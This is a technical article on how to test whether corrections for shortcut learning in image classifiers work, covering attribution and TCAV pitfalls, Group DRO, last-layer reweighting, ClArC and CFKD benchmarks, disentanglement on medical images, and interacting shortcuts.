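Suppose a network tells two birds apart by adding up evidence for the second, and answers "second bird" if the total is positive. On a picture of the first bird, a green box contributes 6 and the bird's shape contributes −2. The total is 4, so the network answers wrongly. If we ignore the signs, the box receives 6/8, or 75%, of the attribution. A correction halves the box's contribution to 3. Its share falls to 3/5, or 60%, but the total is 1, so the answer is still wrong.

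Bareeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in EfficientNet-B0. Correcting only the pictures assigned to the second bird lowered the relevance on the green box from 37.0% to 24.9%, but accuracy on pictures with the box stayed at 6.1%.

A TCAV score can mislead in a similar way if the researcher reuses the CAV from the correction. Suppose two units are each 1 when a ruler is present and 0 otherwise, and the melanoma score is their sum. A poorly fitted CAV, $(1,0)$, captures only the first unit. Training with a penalty on this direction reduces that unit's weight to 0, but the second unit's weight grows from 1 to 2 because rulers still predict the label. The gradient is now $(0,2)$, and its dot product with the CAV is zero for every image, but a ruler still raises the melanoma score by 2. Fitting a new CAV to the corrected network would help here.

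TCAV can also fail to show an improvement. Its score doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it stays at 1 even if a correction makes the ruler's effect on every image ten times smaller.

### What accuracy can miss

Worst-group accuracy measures the network's answers directly, but a cue can have a large effect on the scores without changing many answers. Wang and Lu measured what remains of this effect. If $p$ is the original prediction for an image, $p_{\text{corr}}$ the prediction after correction and $p_{\text{free}}$ the prediction without the cue, their residual is

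$$\mathrm{NCR} = \frac{d(p_{\text{corr}},\,p_{\text{free}})}{d(p,\,p_{\text{free}})} ,$$

where $d$ is a distance between sets of class probabilities. On Waterbirds, two standard corrections, Group DRO and last-layer reweighting, raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 91.0% and 89.8%. Their residuals were still 0.64 and 0.61, only about 30% below the uncorrected network's 0.89. The background was therefore still influencing predictions that had become correct.

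Inserting or removing the cue tests the dependence more directly, if the edit works. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used an image editor to change backgrounds and another model to check the results. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check changed the true type of background. If an edit fails to remove the cue, an unchanged prediction will look like evidence that the network ignores the cue.

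Accuracy on clean images shows how much unintended harm a correction did, but not whether the model still relies on the shortcut. Accuracy at a new hospital can't establish this either, because the shortcut may also work there, as with chest drains, and a drop in accuracy may come from differences between the patients.

### Two corrections that use no explanations

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which depends mostly on the large groups. Group DRO minimises the error of the worst group:

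$$\min_\theta\ \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right) .$$

Here $L_g$ is the average training error in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of images in it, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The term with $C$ gives small groups extra priority, because accuracy on them usually drops more on new images. With $C=1$, it adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392. In practice, training uses all groups at every step and gradually increases the weight of those with high errors. It also needs a strong penalty on large values of $\theta$, so that the network cannot memorise the small groups.

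Last-layer reweighting, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the final layer of the network, on a set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

Alavi's experiments suggest when this assumption holds. The last layer can only use features that the earlier layers have learned. In a network trained from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, retraining only the last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. In a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on birds, retraining the last layer gave 95.7% and retraining the whole network gave 98.2%.

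### Five corrections on small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD in April 2026. To imitate medical projects with little data, they gave each minority group only 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images in most settings.

Each of the five tasks had a different cue: background brightness for the brightness of a square (Squares), watermark opacity for smiling, sex for blond hair, a hospital's colour cast for cancer in tissue slides (Camelyon17), and the size of an ovarian follicle for its maturity (Follicles, a collection of 1,507 microscope images). The first four tasks had two versions each. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other, which left only one minority group.

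The table shows average group accuracy on the test images when the methods that need group labels received the true ones.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | **92.4%** | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
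| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tissue slides, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | **81.3%** | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | **81.8%** |
| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

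CFKD was best in six settings and RR-ClArC in two, but neither helped with the asymmetric tissue slides. On those slides, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender couldn't determine why CFKD failed, because judging its altered tissue images requires a pathologist's knowledge.

The ranking is less clear by worst-group accuracy, where CFKD was best in four settings and RR-ClArC in three. Some of the differences are small. On symmetric blond hair, RR-ClArC beat CFKD by 55.8% to 52.1%, or about six pictures in a group of 165. Even the model with the best score may still rely on the shortcut. On symmetric smiling, CFKD had the highest worst-group accuracy, at only 51.2%.

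### How fair was the comparison?

CFKD had an important advantage because its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, rather than a human expert. The network is a reasonable substitute for a person who can recognise a smile, but it gave CFKD information from unbiased data that the other methods never received. A developer who had such data could train on it directly. Bender helped develop CFKD, which is another reason to want an independent repetition of the comparison.

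The test was particularly hard for last-layer reweighting, which had only 32 images, eight from each group, in every setting except Follicles. These images came from the original training data, and the networks usually classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. The method's developers recommend images that the network has not seen before. With 372 images on Follicles, last-layer reweighting came within 1.2 points of CFKD. Group DRO also started from networks that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers normally use it from the beginning of training.

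Other conditions favoured the ClArC methods. Delzer and Bender searched extensively for good hyperparameters for these methods but ran CFKD mostly with its defaults because it takes so much computation. They corrected only one network per setting, always a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The results are good evidence that CFKD can work with very little data if its teacher is reliable, but they don't establish a general ranking of the methods.

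### Choosing a network with two images

Trying many settings can lead a developer to choose a bad correction when the validation set has only two images from a minority group. Suppose a correction leaves a network that classifies only 10% of that group correctly. It has a 1% chance of getting both validation images right. If the developer tries 100 such settings, and we treat their results as independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. That network would score 100% on the minority group in validation, so the developer would choose it.

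Something like this probably affected the results. On Follicles, where the minority groups in the validation set had more than two images but were still small, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the settings that looked best in validation. Changing only the type of CAV would have given 81.1%. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did better with estimated group labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), although the two sets of labels were almost identical.

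Delzer and Bender estimated the labels with SpRAy to see what happens when nobody has labelled the groups. SpRAy gave usable labels in five of the nine settings: both versions of Squares, symmetric smiling, the asymmetric tissue slides and Follicles. (One sentence in the paper lists symmetric smiling among the failures, but the tables and later discussion show that the asymmetric version failed.) Even in these five settings, people usually had to outline the clusters by hand, and they knew which cue to look for. In symmetric smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. On Follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, worse than with no correction.

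### Reversing the correlation

Müller and Berens tested another family of corrections in their February 2026 benchmark of medical images. Feature disentanglement splits a network's last representation into two parts, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the cue. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2) ,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the error in predicting the diagnosis from $z_1$ and the cue from $z_2$, and $D$ measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. One choice of $D$ is distance correlation, which is high if images that lie far apart in $z_1$ also tend to lie far apart in $z_2$. Another is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate.

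In the benchmark, the cue was stroke thickness in handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays, and an artificial noise filter in eye scans. In training, the cue matched the label in 95% of images. One test set had no correlation between them, and another reversed the correlation, so the cue was misleading in 95% of images. The table shows results for detecting fluid around the lungs in the X-rays. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier recognised the patient's sex from $z_1$, where chance is 50%.

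| Training | AUC, no correlation | AUC, reversed | Sex recognised from $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 46% | 85% |
| Rebalanced groups | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 64% | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 49% | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88% | 85% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 88% | 85% | 52% |

A network can depend strongly on a cue and still get an AUC that looks acceptable on an uncorrelated test. The ordinary network's AUC was 79% on that test, but it did worse than chance when the correlation was reversed. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one sick and one healthy patient, that the network ranks correctly. Suppose it ranks all pairs correctly when the cue helps, 90% when both patients have the same sex, and 40% when the cue misleads. In the uncorrelated test, these kinds of pair make up 25%, 50% and 25% of the total, which gives an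 AUC of 80%. In the reversed test, the cue misleads in about 90% of pairs, and the AUC is 45%. These rates are invented, but the AUCs they give are close to the measured ones.

Rebalancing draws images from the small groups more often during training. On the X-rays, it did almost as well as the best disentanglement methods, although $z_1$ still contained more information about sex. This doesn't prove that the diagnosis used that information, but if someone later retrained the last layer on biased data, the new layer could use it again. On the eye scans, rebalancing scored 90% in the reversed test and combining it with distance correlation scored 98%, but the results for rebalancing varied widely between training runs.

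Training time may decide between methods that perform equally well. Training on the X-rays took 2 minutes with rebalancing, 3 with rebalancing and distance correlation, and 52 with mutual information. All of these methods required labels for the cue. On the digits, none of them made much difference until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of cases, so if a correction changes nothing, there may have been little to correct.

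### When another shortcut takes over

The benchmark controlled one cue at a time, but real datasets often contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. They tested this on UrbanCars, the car pictures with two shortcuts, and on ImageNet photographs, where adding a watermark lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The problem affected many kinds of network and even methods designed to remove shortcuts. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, combines several final layers to deal with several shortcuts at once.

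Alavi's theory offers an explanation in which the second shortcut does not have to become stronger. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a fixed strength, and the network is right if

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j > 0 .$$

Suppose the bird has a strength of 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4. If the background is helpful and the watermark misleading, the total is $3+2-4=1$, and the answer is right. If a correction then removes the background's influence, the total falls to $3-4=-1$, and the answer is wrong. The watermark is no stronger than before, but the background no longer compensates for it. When both cues are misleading, the same correction raises the total from −3 to −1, so the worst group's total improves even though another group's gets worse.

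Bird photographs with both cues showed this pattern. Alavi trained networks on copies with varied backgrounds, varied watermarks or both:

| Cue varied in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Reporting only worst-group accuracy would hide the losses of 3.8 and 5.7 points. The losses were much larger when Alavi planted eight shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures and corrected for four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups in which only the four uncorrected shortcuts were misleading.

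The eight shortcuts also caused an intervention test to fail. The test counted how often changing one cue changed the answer, which rarely happened because the other seven cues still supported the original answer. It found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, whereas a test that measured changes in the class score found all eight. Researchers should therefore record both changed answers and changes in the class score.

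The linear model may not cover every case. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for correcting several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that a network may rely less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is also present, but it leaves open how shortcuts interact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual tests can confirm that a network avoids a known shortcut, but not that it now uses meaningful features.

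### An order for the tests

These results suggest five steps for testing a correction, in this order:

1. **Fix the decision rule.** Before correcting the network, decide which accuracies will count, how much loss on clean images is acceptable and how to choose the settings. Keep a separate test set with enough images in every group. With 100 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points. Alavi had recorded predictions of how many faulty edits training could tolerate, and they turned out to be too optimistic. Because they were on record, readers can see that the better-fitting formula came afterwards.

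2. **Train a clean control.** Train a network of the same design on data in which the cue is absent or unrelated to the label, and run every test on it too. If a pasted ruler lowers the control's accuracy by 3 points, a similar drop in the corrected network may only mean that the ruler covers part of the lesion. A control also shows what is achievable. In Alavi's cat and dog pictures, the animals alone supported an accuracy of about 73%, so a worst-group accuracy of 71% after correction was close to the limit.

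3. **Insert and remove the cue.** Do this in images of every class, and inspect a sample of the edits. As a comparison, use an edit of the same kind that should not matter, such as replacing one forest with another. When Alavi compared edits with simple changes such as flips and crops instead, 10 of 30 harmless edits looked like shortcuts. Edited images used for training need the same inspection. In the bird photographs with varied backgrounds, pasting in the wrong bird in 5% of the edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

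4. **Look for other shortcuts.** Repeat the original search on the corrected network, since its attribution maps and internal units may have changed. Then report accuracy for every combination of known cues, including the groups that got worse.

5. **Test on data from elsewhere.** Choose a place where the cue has a different relationship to the label, and leave the network and its decision threshold unchanged. For a network that detects collapsed lungs, this could mean a hospital's untreated patients, who have no chest drains yet.
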